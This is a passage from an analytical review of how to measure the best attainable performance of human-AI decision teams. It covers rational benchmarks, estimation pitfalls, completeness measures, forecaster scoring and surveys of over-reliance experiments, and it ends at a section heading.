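Hemmer and colleagues' measure covers a possibility that Guo and colleagues' framework leaves out, that a human and an AI who are each wrong alone could find the right answer together. In one of Hemmer and colleagues' examples, a radiologist suspects a malignant cancer and an AI finds no cancer, but the correct diagnosis is a benign one. They might reach it by combining the radiologist's knowledge of the patient's history with the regions of the X-ray that the AI relied on. The derived task excludes that answer because both of its options are wrong.

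*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) distinguishes complementarity across instances, where each case goes to whichever member handles it better, from complementarity within an instance, where both members' contributions to a single case are combined. The derived task counts only the first kind.

This is a serious gap for numerical estimates. Suppose a person and an AI each estimate house prices. Their errors are independent, equally large on average and as often too high as too low, and nothing shows which estimate is closer for a given house. Choosing between the estimates gains nothing, so the baseline and the benchmark are equal and the attainable gain is zero. But averaging the two estimates halves the expected squared error, so a team that did this would beat what the framework treats as the best attainable score. The situation is plausible, since in Hemmer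 and colleagues' first experiment people valued houses with the help of an AI's estimate and a photograph that the AI had not seen.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave continuous answers to future work. The framework for charts already provides part of the solution, because its rational agent can give any answer the task allows. An analyst could let the decision-maker in a team do the same and compute the best attainable payoff as before. Separating reliance loss from discrimination loss is harder with continuous answers. If the person estimates $300,000, the AI estimates $400,000 and the final estimate is $360,000, the decision-maker has followed neither, so the reliance level is undefined.

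Even with yes-or-no questions, a team could in principle beat the benchmark R, which is the best score attainable with the recorded information. The person may know how sure they were of their first answer, and that can be a good clue to whether the AI is right. If the experiment records the answer but not the confidence, the signal v leaves out something the person used.

### The choice of payoff

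The benchmark also changes with the payoff. Suppose all 100 disagreements are about whether a patient has a disease, and in each the AI's answer is yes and the person's is no. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy is still to follow the AI only in routine cases.

Now suppose that a false alarm loses one point and missing the disease loses three. In an unusual case, the patient has a 40% chance of having the disease, so following the AI has an expected loss of 0.6 points, and keeping the person's answer has an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points. The decision-maker should therefore follow the AI in unusual cases as well. The appropriate reliance level rises from 60% to 100%, and the attainable gain disappears because the best policy is the same as the baseline.

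A doctor who still followed the AI only in routine cases could expect 12 false alarms and 16 missed diseases, for a total loss of 60 points. Always following the AI would lose 36. Under the second payoff, the doctor's decisions are 24 points worse than simply following the AI, even though they are optimal under the first.

A researcher can specify how much each error counts by announcing the payoff, but a hospital may have no agreed figure for how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm. An evaluator who compares the hospital's doctors with a benchmark is therefore also judging how they weigh these two errors.

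The second payoff also makes the shares undefined, because Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the attainable gain, which is now zero. When the gain is small but not zero, a trivial loss can be several hundred percent of it. In such cases, researchers would do better to report the losses in points.

### Limited time and attention

One objection to the benchmark is that people with limited time and attention can't be expected to reach it. In a footnote, Wu and colleagues give the extreme case of an uncertain forecast shown as an animation of one possible outcome after another, which a rational agent would watch forever to learn the exact probabilities. Kale and colleagues compared this kind of animation with other displays that carried the same information for such an agent. People who had to report a probability distinguished the cases least well with the animation. Wu and colleagues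 suggest that people often stop watching early.

The objection has force because it resembles the case against perfect hindsight. An evaluator who uses the rational benchmark excuses people for lacking information that nobody could have had, so it seems inconsistent to fault them for missing conclusions they had no time to reach. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper on the design of artificial agents, distinguishes the two kinds of limit. Perfect rationality means maximising expected utility given one's beliefs, which does not require omniscience. But as the economist Herbert Simon pointed out, real decision-makers also have limited time and powers of deliberation. The paper describes a more forgiving standard, type II rationality, which applies to the deliberation and the resulting action together.

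The benchmark can account for the effort of thinking. Resource-rational analysis, as *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes it, includes a penalty for cognitive effort in the agent's utility function. In rational inattention, a related theory from economics, the agent maximises the expected payoff minus a penalty that grows with how much the information reduces uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) applies this theory to tasks such as choosing among about 1,000 possible labels for an image. Working out the true label may take more effort than a right answer is worth, so a person may rationally settle for a less informative signal that is easier to use. A short list of likely labels can help by reducing the effort.

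*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a simple case in which the user of a prediction tool can either ignore the tool and act on what they already believe, or process its output and lose some of their score for each unit of information. We can apply the same choice to the 100 disagreements. Knowing whether a case is routine or unusual reduces the uncertainty about whether the AI is right by about 0.12 bits on average, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and raises the expected score by 0.08 points per case. If attention lowers the score by more than about two thirds of a point per bit, the best policy is to follow the AI every time. Under the framework of Guo and colleagues, someone who did this would have a reliance loss of 100%.

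Such costs are realistic in experiments, where the reward for attention is often small. Guo and colleagues sketch a design in which each right answer earns 50 cents, so distinguishing the two kinds of case would be worth four cents per disagreement. A participant who took 20 seconds each time would earn $7.20 an hour for doing so. In a similar example from Wu and colleagues, people decide whether to salt a parking lot before a possible frost. They can expect to earn 92.0 cents per decision if they ignore the forecast and 94.3 cents if they use it perfectly. Wu and colleagues call this incentive badly designed if the aim is to make people look at the forecast.

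Wu and colleagues reply that the framework is "not intended as a theory" of how people make decisions. Hullman and colleagues make the same point about rational models in general. They use the rational agent as a well-understood standard for measuring how people deviate from it, and don't expect people to behave like it. They add that anyone who rejects this standard should justify another with equal rigour.

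Because the benchmark is an upper bound, it can be correct even if nobody reaches it, which answers critics who consider it a false description of human behaviour. Researchers can use it to show that a task left little room for improvement, or that people performed worse because the information took effort to process. If two displays carry the same information and people do worse with one of them, that display is probably harder to use. Similarly, in the framework, explanations of an AI's answer add nothing for a rational decision-maker who already has the case and the answer, so if they help people, they must do so by making existing information easier to use.

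The reply does not establish how much of the gap below the benchmark is worth closing. A team that achieves a quarter of the attainable gain may have been careless, or it may have stopped when further effort was no longer worthwhile. The loss is the same size in both cases, and words such as "over-reliance" suggest a fault in both.

Models that include a penalty for attention partly meet the demand for rigour, since they derive the best behaviour from stated assumptions. But analysts rarely know how large the penalty should be, and if they can choose it freely, they can excuse almost any failure to use information by setting it high enough. One way to test such an excuse would be to pay people more for right answers. If they then told the cases apart better, some of the earlier loss arose because they had not found the effort worthwhile. If they did no better, they may have been unable to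 see the difference between the cases, or may not have known how often the AI was right on each kind of case.

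## Estimating the best attainable performance from data

The benchmark of 72 in the example of 100 disagreements depended on the AI's chances of being right in routine and unusual cases. An analyst has to estimate those chances from a limited sample of decisions. With two kinds of case and thousands of decisions, the analyst can simply count how often the AI was right in each kind. But in many experiments the signal includes a defendant's profile or the text of a review, so hardly any signal occurs twice.

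Guo and colleagues explain how to analyze their imagined experiment, in which 200 people each judge 20 defendants. To calculate the baseline, the analyst adds up what the 4,000 decisions would have earned if everyone had always followed their own first judgment, does the same for always following the AI, and keeps the higher total. The rational benchmark is harder to calculate because the analyst has to find the better choice separately for each signal, and there may be almost as many signals as cases. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate one estimate that tends to be too high and another that tends to be too low.

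### Treating the sample as the truth

To estimate the upper bound, the analyst treats the sample as the true distribution. If the AI was right in three of the four cases with a certain signal, the analyst takes its chance of being right to be 75% and credits the ideal decision-maker with three right answers out of four. Guo and colleagues call this overfitting, because it fits the decision-maker's choice to chance patterns in the sample.

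An estimate of the best attainable performance can be much too high when each signal appears only a few times in the data. Suppose an analyst flips each of many fair coins twice, and the only signal is the coin's serial number, which has nothing to do with the result. Nobody can expect to call more than 50% of the flips correctly. The analyst estimates the ceiling by choosing the more common result for each serial number. Half the time, a coin's two flips match, and this choice gets both right. The other half of the time they differ, and either choice gets one right. The estimated ceiling is therefore, on average, 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%.

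| Flips per signal | Estimated ceiling | True ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 69% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 50% |

The excess is roughly 40 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of flips per signal, so reducing it to one point takes about 1,600 flips per signal. Collecting more signals doesn't help, because a million flips with a million different serial numbers still give an estimate of 100%. Having 20 people judge the same defendant doesn't help either, because the 20 decisions share a single outcome, and anyone who can recognise the profile in the data also knows whether that defendant was re-arrested.

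When every case is unique, the rational benchmark, E[max(E[h | v], E[m | v])], equals the perfect-hindsight score. The average payoff from the human's answer given the signal, E[h | v], is then an average over one case, so it equals h, and E[m | v] likewise equals m. The benchmark therefore becomes E[max(h, m)]. An analyst who used it to avoid judging people by luck would still be doing so.

The inflated ceiling also distorts the two losses. The team that followed the AI in 80 of the 100 disagreements could expect to get 66 right. The table compares its losses under the true benchmark with the losses an analyst would calculate after recording a unique description of every case.

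| | True benchmark | Every case unique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling | 72 | 100 |
| Attainable gain over the baseline of 64 | 8 | 36 |
| Best score when following the AI in 80 cases | 68 | 84 |
| Reliance loss | 4 points (50%) | 16 points (44%) |
| Discrimination loss | 2 points (25%) | 18 points (50%) |
| Share of the gain achieved | 25% | 6% |

The room for improvement seems to be 34 points when it is really 6. The reliance loss quadruples in points but falls as a percentage of the attainable gain, which has grown from 8 to 36 points. Discrimination loss now looks like a bigger problem than reliance loss, when it is really the smaller one. Comparisons between experiments also become less reliable. If one study has many cases per signal and another has only one, the same two-point improvement over the baseline could count as 25% of the attainable gain in the first and 6% in the second.

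### Grouping similar cases

For the lower bound, the analyst merges similar signals. Guo and colleagues give the example of k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts cases with similar features into k groups. The analyst then treats each case's group as its signal and finds the better choice for each group. Grouping discards information, so the best score attainable with the groups is never above the benchmark.

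But very small groups lead to overfitting again. Guo and colleagues guard against this with cross-validation, learning the best choices from one part of the data and scoring them on another. In the coin-flip example, the choices would score about 50% on the new flips however many groups there were. With real cases, using more groups captures more of the real differences but also widens the gap between the scores on the two parts of the data, so the analyst chooses the number of groups that best balances these two effects.

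The lower bound is closer to the best attainable performance when the groups reflect what matters for the decision. Suppose the algorithm forms two groups from the 100 disagreements and puts three quarters of the routine cases in the first and three quarters of the unusual ones in the second. On average, the AI would then be right in 40 of the 55 cases in the first group and 24 of the 45 in the second. Following the AI is the better choice in both groups, so the estimate is 64 and the attainable gain appears to be zero. If the algorithm sorted nine tenths of each kind correctly, the estimate would be 67.6, a gain of 3.6 points, which is less than half of the attainable eight.

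If even the upper bound is close to the baseline, there was little to gain. This was the case in the experiment with fake hotel reviews, where Guo and colleagues based their main results on the upper bound. To argue that a team could have scored much higher, an analyst needs a lower bound well above the team's score, because a high upper bound is poor evidence for that claim. Guo and colleagues repeated their analyses with grouped signals and reached the same conclusions.

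They measure the remaining uncertainty with the bootstrap, by drawing many random samples from the recorded decisions, recalculating everything for each, and looking at how much the results vary. This shows how much an estimate depends on which decisions happened to be recorded, but it doesn't correct a method that always errs in the same direction. For the coin flips with one flip per signal, every sample would give a ceiling of 100%, so the analyst would report a wrong number with no uncertainty. Drawing decisions one at a time also treats the 20 judgments by one person as if they came from 20 different people, which can make the results look more certain than they are.

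### Training a predictor

In their later paper on information complementarities, Guo and colleagues replace the groups with a predictor. The analyst trains an algorithm to estimate the probability of each outcome from the signal, chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given those probabilities, and scores that action against the actual outcome. This works for signals as complex as an X-ray image. Guo and colleagues say the analyst should cross-validate the predictor and check its calibration. For example, an outcome should occur in about 40% of the cases where the predictor gives it a 40% chance.

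Calibration matters because the imaginary decision-maker treats the predicted probabilities as correct. In the umbrella example, if a predictor gives the wetter days a 20% chance of rain instead of the correct 40%, the decision-maker never takes the umbrella and averages −25 instead of −20, so the forecast seems worthless. Predicting 60% for those days would do no harm, because 40% and 60% are both above the one-third threshold for taking the umbrella.

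Good calibration isn't enough, however. A predictor that gives a 25% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated in this example, since it rains on a quarter of all days, but it leads to −25. Guo and colleagues prove that calibration limits how far the estimate can fall below the best result an analyst could get by swapping the actions that the predictor led to, for instance by taking the umbrella whenever it led to leaving it. This shortfall is at most twice the average calibration error multiplied by the range of possible payoffs. The bound doesn't cover the shortfall from the true ceiling, and even the shortfall it does cover could be substantial here. With payoffs between −100 and 0, an average calibration error of two percentage points allows a shortfall of four points, when the whole forecast is worth only five.

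The choice of algorithm can make a large difference to the estimate. Guo and colleagues tried three algorithms on the same task, predicting heart problems from chest X-rays, with a payoff of one minus the squared error. The estimated value of the X-ray, over knowing only how common heart problems are, was 0.086 with linear regression, 0.108 with gradient boosting (which combines many decision trees) and 0.076 with a neural network. Gradient boosting was also the best calibrated, so they take this result as support for choosing predictors by calibration. But the figures seem inconsistent. The neural network had the highest average payoff, 0.853, so it should also have given the largest value if all three were compared with the same no-information score.

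A predictor's average score on new cases gives a lower bound on the best attainable performance, because no predictor can beat the best use of the same signal. A weak predictor therefore makes people look closer to the best attainable performance than they are. If a team ignored half of the information in an X-ray and the predictor missed the same half, the team would seem to have done all it could.

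Unrecorded information, such as how sure people were of their first answers, also lowers the estimate. Judges and doctors often have such private information. If a person consistently scores above the estimated maximum, that is a clear sign that they knew something the data lack. A person who knew more but used it badly is harder to notice, because their score may stay below the estimate. Overfitting raises the estimate, so a believable figure may be the result of two errors that cancel.

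### How much of the predictable variation a theory captures

Economists have the same problem when they test theories of human behaviour, since people's choices are partly unpredictable and even a perfect theory would make errors. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, propose a measure called completeness, the fraction of the predictable variation in the data that a model captures. The working paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), gives the formula:

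Completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest attainable error)

The naive error is the error of a simple rule, such as guessing at random. The formula has the same structure as the one for the share of the attainable gain that a human-AI team achieves, with the naive rule as the baseline and the lowest attainable error as the benchmark.

In one test, 179 students stated the smallest sure payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. The naive rule, which predicts that people value a lottery at its average prize, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, had an error of 67.38. The theory therefore removed only 35% of the naive rule's error. But no theory that predicts from the lottery alone could remove all of it, because students disagreed about what the same lottery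 was worth.

To estimate the lowest attainable error, Fudenberg and colleagues used a lookup table, which predicts that a student will give each lottery the average price other students gave it. The data contained 8,906 prices, about 178 per lottery. The table's error was 65.58, so the theory's completeness was (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 95%. A better theory of how people value lotteries could hardly have improved the predictions without more information, such as how each student had priced other lotteries.

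The lookup table resembles Guo and colleagues' upper bound, since both treat every distinct signal separately. But Fudenberg and colleagues test the table on data that wasn't used to build it, so with too little data it underestimates the best attainable performance instead of overestimating it. They show this by predicting the eighth flip from the first seven in 21,975 sequences of eight coin flips that people made up. Always predicting a 50% chance of heads has a squared error of 0.25. The table's error was 0.2441 with all the data but 0.2592 with a tenth of it. An analyst with only the smaller sample would have concluded that the first seven flips contain no useful information.

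Even the full sample may be too small for this task. There are 128 possible openings of seven flips, and estimating a separate chance for each adds about 0.0016 to the table's squared error. Without this estimation error, the lowest attainable error would be about 0.2425. The best theory Fudenberg and colleagues tested had an error of 0.2492, which makes it 14% complete by their estimate but only about 11% complete after the correction. They consider the sample large enough because the table's error barely fell as they added the last 30% of the data. The remaining estimation error is tiny in absolute terms, but it matters because even the best possible predictions of these flips would reduce the error only slightly.

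The result also depends on which cases and features the researchers use. A theory of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete for one set of games and 97% complete for another set, where one move was much better than the rest against a random opponent. For the made-up coin flips, a table based only on the number of heads in the first seven flips achieved 59% of the improvement possible with the full sequence. A researcher who had recorded only that number would have mistaken this partial improvement for the maximum.

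Lookup tables are impractical when most signals are unique. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) recommends a flexible machine learning algorithm as the best-case benchmark instead, and reports that several economic models were nearly complete by that benchmark. It also acknowledges that the algorithms might do better with more data, in which case the models would be less complete than they seem.

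A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything, and Fudenberg and colleagues could not rule this out for prospect theory. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure for this problem, restrictiveness, which tests how well a model can fit artificial data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version of completeness that gives theories a lower score if they allow many poor predictions as well as good ones.

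### Scoring forecasters against one another

Sometimes the best attainable performance can't be credibly estimated. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Each question has only one outcome, and the signal is everything a forecaster could find out. An analyst could train a predictor on past questions, but there would be no particular reason to think it was the best possible forecaster.

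An analyst can remove much of the luck by comparing forecasters on the same questions. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 12%. Under the Brier score, their penalties are 0.81 and 0.77 if the event happens and about 0.01 each if it doesn't. Each penalty depends heavily on the outcome, but the difference between them changes by only 0.04. If both had said 10%, the difference would be zero either way, so the luck that remains comes from the questions on which forecasters disagree.

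Metaculus used this approach to compare ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on 99 questions. It hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them, and combined the forecasts within each team, usually by taking the median. The bots' head-to-head score was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means that the teams did equally well and a negative score means that the bots did worse. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which a count of wins does not measure.

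The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they had reached −0.26 by summer 2026, a difference that was far from statistically significant. The result depends on how the teams are made up, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Relative scores can show some room for improvement. If both teams could find the same information, a score of −20 means the bots could have done at least 20 points better, because the professionals did. The score doesn't show how much better than the professionals anyone could have done. When the score is close to zero, both teams may be near the limit of what was predictable, or both may have missed the same clues.

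## What surveys of published experiments found

The best attainable performance is a fair standard only for people who had the information needed to reach it. Hullman and colleagues reviewed experiments on AI-assisted decisions and found that, in most of them, researchers did not give participants this information.

### A survey of 46 studies

Hullman and colleagues drew a random sample of 46 studies from Lai and colleagues' review of experiments on human-AI decision-making. The review covered computing and language-technology venues from 2018 to 2021, though three of the sampled papers are older. Seven of the 46 dealt with matters that have no right answer, such as taste in music or whether an algorithm seems fair. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as relying too much on the AI.

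For each of the 39, Hullman and colleagues asked whether an ideal decision-maker could have worked out the best response from what the researchers told participants.

| Did participants have enough information? | Studies |
| --- | --- |
| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
| Only in some conditions | 3 |
| No | 25 |
| The paper is too vague to tell | 4 |

Ten of the 39 studies (26%) therefore met the standard in at least one condition. If all four unclear studies also met it, the share would be 36%.

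Only seven studies used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to analyse their answers. Fourteen paid a flat rate, which gives participants no financial reason to prefer one answer to another, so they have to guess what the researcher will count as good. According to the paper's appendix, four studies both gave enough information in every condition and kept to one scoring rule. The appendix lists one of those four as paying a flat rate, which Hullman and colleagues elsewhere treat as incompatible with using the same rule for payment and analysis.

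Even researchers who gave enough information rarely compared the results with the best attainable score. Some told participants how accurate the AI had been on test data but showed them cases on which its accuracy differed. A participant who sensibly acted on the stated figure could seem to rely on the AI too much or too little.

The exact percentage depends on judgment calls. Jessica Hullman wrote in a blog post about an earlier version of the survey that 6 of 35 studies (17%) met the standard. That version set aside 11 of the 46 papers instead of 7, partly because it treated some as purely descriptive. The two coders split the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones, so many classifications come from one person's reading. The sample is also small, so if it is typical of a much larger literature, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 41%, which is still a minority.

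A bigger limitation is that the survey covers studies only through 2021, before chatbots became widely used. In all of them, an AI predicted a category or a number. The survey can't show whether researchers have improved their methods since, or how often experiments with chatbots meet the standard. Meeting it is probably harder with a chatbot, because every answer is a new piece of text and can be partly right.

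### What participants need to know

The standard exists because a choice is not a mistake if the person had no means of finding a better one. Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary experiment in which 500 people each decide whether to book 20 flights. Participants see details such as the airline and departure time, an AI's prediction of whether the flight will be delayed, and the AI's confidence in that prediction. They know that the AI predicts 80% of flights correctly. They start with $10 and lose 50 cents each time they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. A randomly chosen group also sees an explanation of each prediction. This group follows wrong advice more often, and the imaginary researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

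Nobody in either group could have worked out the chance of a delay, because the researchers didn't say how common delays are and the confidence figure doesn't account for which way the AI predicted. Suppose the AI has 70% confidence in its predictions for 100 flights. It predicts that 80 will be on time and is right about 64 of them, and it predicts that 20 will be delayed and is right about six. The 70% figure is accurate across all 100 flights, but a predicted delay has only a 30% chance of happening. Anyone who trusts the confidence figure will turn down those 20 flights, even though participants should book them. This would not happen if the figure were exact for each flight, but confidence figures are usually accurate only on average over many cases.

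The remedy is to tell participants the chance that the AI is right given both the flight's details and the prediction. They would then know the chance of a delay without needing to know how common delays are.

Without this change, participants have to guess what they weren't told, and someone who has just had three delayed flights will guess differently from someone who rarely flies. Hullman and colleagues call the resulting variation "heterogeneity by design". Because the researchers assigned explanations at random, the experiment would still show that explanations changed behaviour, but not that the people who saw them decided badly. The researchers also measured outcome-graded reliance, by counting how often people followed advice that proved wrong, so even with the change they would need to compare each choice with the best one available.

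### Four sources of loss

When participants do have enough information, researchers can ask which of the four errors on Hullman and colleagues' list caused a loss. Another version of the flight example shows how the errors differ. The payoffs, in dollars, are:

| | On time | Delayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Book | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Don't book | −0.50 | 0.80 |

With these payoffs, booking is better if the chance of a delay is below about 36%. Suppose that 20% of flights are delayed, and that the AI predicts a delay for 60% of those and for 15% of the punctual ones. Delayed flights with a predicted delay then make up 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of all flights, and punctual flights with a predicted delay make up 0.8 × 0.15 = 12%. A predicted delay therefore has a 50% chance of happening. The best choice is not to book, which earns 15 cents on average, while booking loses 25 cents. Four people might book anyway,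 for different reasons:

| Source of loss | What goes wrong | Chance of delay the person arrives at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior loss | Thinks only 5% of flights are delayed | 17% |
| Receiver loss | Misreads the prediction as "on time" | 11% |
| Updating loss | Knows all the figures but revises the 20% too little | 30% |
| Optimisation loss | Works out the right chance but still books | 50% |

Each of them gives up an expected 40 cents, and a researcher cannot tell from the booking alone which error they made. To find out, the researcher could ask participants how common they think delays are, what the AI predicted, and how likely they now think a delay is. Hullman and colleagues leave to future work the question of when researchers can estimate the separate losses reliably. They warn that any test for one of these errors also tests whether participants understood the task.

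If the researchers never mentioned that 20% of flights are delayed, the first person was guessing when they said 5%, and the instructions caused the loss.

### How researchers define over-reliance

The survey by Hullman and colleagues concerned what participants knew, while other reviews show how researchers define the fault they are looking for. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a review of about 60 papers for Microsoft, defines over-reliance as users accepting incorrect AI outputs. The definition does not depend on whether the user could have known this.

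Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024) added a cause to their definition of over-reliance in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a follow-up on generative AI. Under the new definition, users over-rely when they accept incorrect outputs because they overestimate the system or underestimate themselves. Someone who judged both correctly but accepted an incorrect output through bad luck would not count. They also noted that most studies grade reliance by outcome, and suggested that grading the user's strategy may suit generative AI better. Yet their summary still describes appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones.

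Outcome grading was still in use in 2026, both in the papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed and in new experiments with language models. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. On one type of question, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of its two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Gor and colleagues define under-reliance as keeping a wrong first answer when an AI had offered the right one, and over-reliance as giving up a right first answer when at least one AI was wrong. They found an under-reliance rate of 3.9% and an over-reliance rate of 1.7%, and state that the optimal rate for both is 0%.

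In a footnote, they concede that 0% is unrealistic because some questions are badly written or out of date. But a team couldn't expect to reach 0% even if every question were flawless, because players who don't know an answer have to judge which teammate is more likely to be right.

This affects one of their main findings. When a team and one AI gave the same wrong answer and the other AI was right, the team failed to switch in 64.5% of cases, which Gor and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. Suppose that whenever a team and one AI agree against the other AI, the shared answer is right 70% of the time and the other AI's answer 20% of the time. The best policy is then to keep the shared answer every time, but an evaluator grading by outcome would record 100% under-reliance. To find out whether the players switched too rarely, Gor and colleagues would need to include the cases where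 the shared answer was right, which their rate leaves out.

On another type of question, the first player or AI to buzz in could answer, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could mute an AI that kept getting answers wrong. Gor and colleagues compared the timing of these decisions with that of an imaginary team that knew in advance how every question would turn out. By this standard, 73% of the mutings came too late. Gor and colleagues acknowledge that no real team could match the imaginary one, but still treat the delays as a sign of poorly calibrated trust. A team learns that an AI is unreliable by watching it make mistakes, so even a perfect learner would often mute it later than the imaginary team would. The teams still achieved 79% of the greatest possible gain from muting, which is impressive because reaching that maximum would require perfect hindsight.

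### Teams compared with their better member

A meta-analysis compares average performance, so it doesn't need to grade individual decisions. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Their larger 2026 analysis of generative AI had similar results.

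The rational baseline is the accuracy of the human or the AI alone, whichever is higher, but participants could choose to match it only if they knew which was more accurate. In one of the experiments, the AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for teams. A participant who knew the first two figures could have expected to do four points better than the teams by accepting every prediction, but one who didn't know how poorly people do at this task might reasonably have trusted their own reading of a review. The meta-analysis can't distinguish people who ignored what they knew from people who had too little information, and the survey by Hullman and colleagues suggests that many had too little.

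In another experiment by the hotel-review researchers, people identified birds. The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 81% and people working with the AI 90%. The teams did better than either alone, which is called complementary performance, but these figures don't show the best attainable score, which might have been 91% or 97%.

Comparing a team with its better member also creates a small statistical bias against the team, because the member who scores higher tends to have had good luck. If the human and the AI would both score 70% in the long run, and each measurement has a standard error of three points, the higher score will average 71.7%. A team that also scores 70% in the long run would then seem to fall short by 1.7 points. The bias matters most when the two members are about equally good, so it can't explain the large shortfalls that Vaccaro and colleagues found where the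 AI was clearly better.

Teams beat both the people and the AI working alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where it outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the same habits could produce both results. For example, a person might accept half of the AI's right advice and a fifth of its wrong advice. If the AI is right in 30 of 100 disagreements, the person gets 15 + 56 = 71 right, one more than by never following the AI. If the AI is right in 70, the person gets 35 + 24 = 59 right, 11 fewer than by always following it. The person distinguishes good advice from bad equally well in both cases but favours their own answer, which leads to more mistakes when the AI is better.

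The type of task made a significant difference, while explanations and confidence scores made none on average. Teams did worse by 0.27 when they chose from a fixed set of options and better by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, although the second figure was not significantly different from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the experiments may not have been well designed for teams to succeed.

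### Experiments without feedback

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reexamines the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

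Teams fell short of their better member by 0.17 standard deviations without feedback and beat it by 0.12 with feedback. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and Berger and colleagues call the evidence for a difference tentative. The difference was larger in experiments where the AI explained its advice. Those teams fell short by 0.31 without feedback and beat their better member by 0.30 with it, though the second estimate was again uncertain. One interpretation is that feedback can help people learn which explanations to believe.

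No experiment in the set varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the papers with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues obtained similar results when they adjusted, one at a time, for the other characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded. But with only ten papers, they could not rule out other explanations, and they called for experiments that vary feedback directly.

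Feedback can give participants the information that Hullman and colleagues found missing, since people who see the outcomes can estimate how often the AI is right. But 30 cases give only a rough estimate. If an AI is right 75% of the time and a person 65% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the person's record after 30 cases will be at least as good as the AI's about a quarter of the time. Participants need even more cases to learn which kinds the AI handles badly. A fair benchmark for such an experiment therefore has to start low and rise as participants see more outcomes.

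The trivia tournament gave its players more to learn from, since they could watch the AIs succeed and fail over several rounds. When the two AIs disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75%. Some of that rise may be due to the questions, which had a different theme in each game. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first answers and 59.4% for an AI picked at random. Even someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have been right 77.6% of the time. However, the question writers had deliberately chosen questions on which people and AIs have different strengths, so complementary performance was easier to achieve than usual.

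### Realistic and artificial tasks

One objection to the standard set by Hullman and colleagues is that people at work don't receive a list of probabilities and payoffs. A doctor has to judge from experience how common a disease is and how bad it would be to miss it. If researchers can criticise decisions only when participants have all this information, they may study artificial tasks that reveal little about how doctors make decisions.

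Hullman and colleagues reply that leaving information out does not make an experiment realistic. Unlike people choosing a real flight, participants in an experiment don't care about arriving on time, whatever the instructions omit. Participants who have to rely on their own beliefs about delays will score well only if those beliefs happen to match the researcher's data, so the researcher would be testing how well they guessed.

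This reply is most convincing for people recruited online to do an unfamiliar task. Experts bring relevant knowledge, but it can mislead them in an experiment. A radiologist who knows that 2% of the scans in their clinic show cancer starts from the wrong rate if the researcher has selected scans so that half show cancer. Telling the radiologist how the scans were selected removes the problem without making the rest of the task less realistic.

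But the objection is right that a well-defined task can still be pointless. In another of Hullman and colleagues' examples, participants see an election forecast, say whether they would vote, and earn a bonus if their candidate wins. Voting costs nothing and has no effect on the result, so neither choice is better and there is no basis for saying that one forecast display leads to better decisions than another. If the researchers added a small cost for voting and explained how they decide the winner, the best choice would be never to vote. The experiment would then measure how many people had misunderstood the instructions. Hullman and colleagues accept that giving participants enough information is necessary for a meaningful experiment but not sufficient.

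The standard also restricts only conclusions about how good people's decisions were. Researchers can leave a task open if they want to describe how people approach it or test whether an AI changes what they do. If they also want to evaluate the decisions, Hullman and colleagues suggest the method of Guo and colleagues, which tests whether people chose well between their own first answer and the AI's. This method accounts for what participants already knew, at least as far as it affected their first answer. To choose well, participants would still need some way of learning how often their own first answers and the AI's are right.

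## Three controlled experiments analysed again

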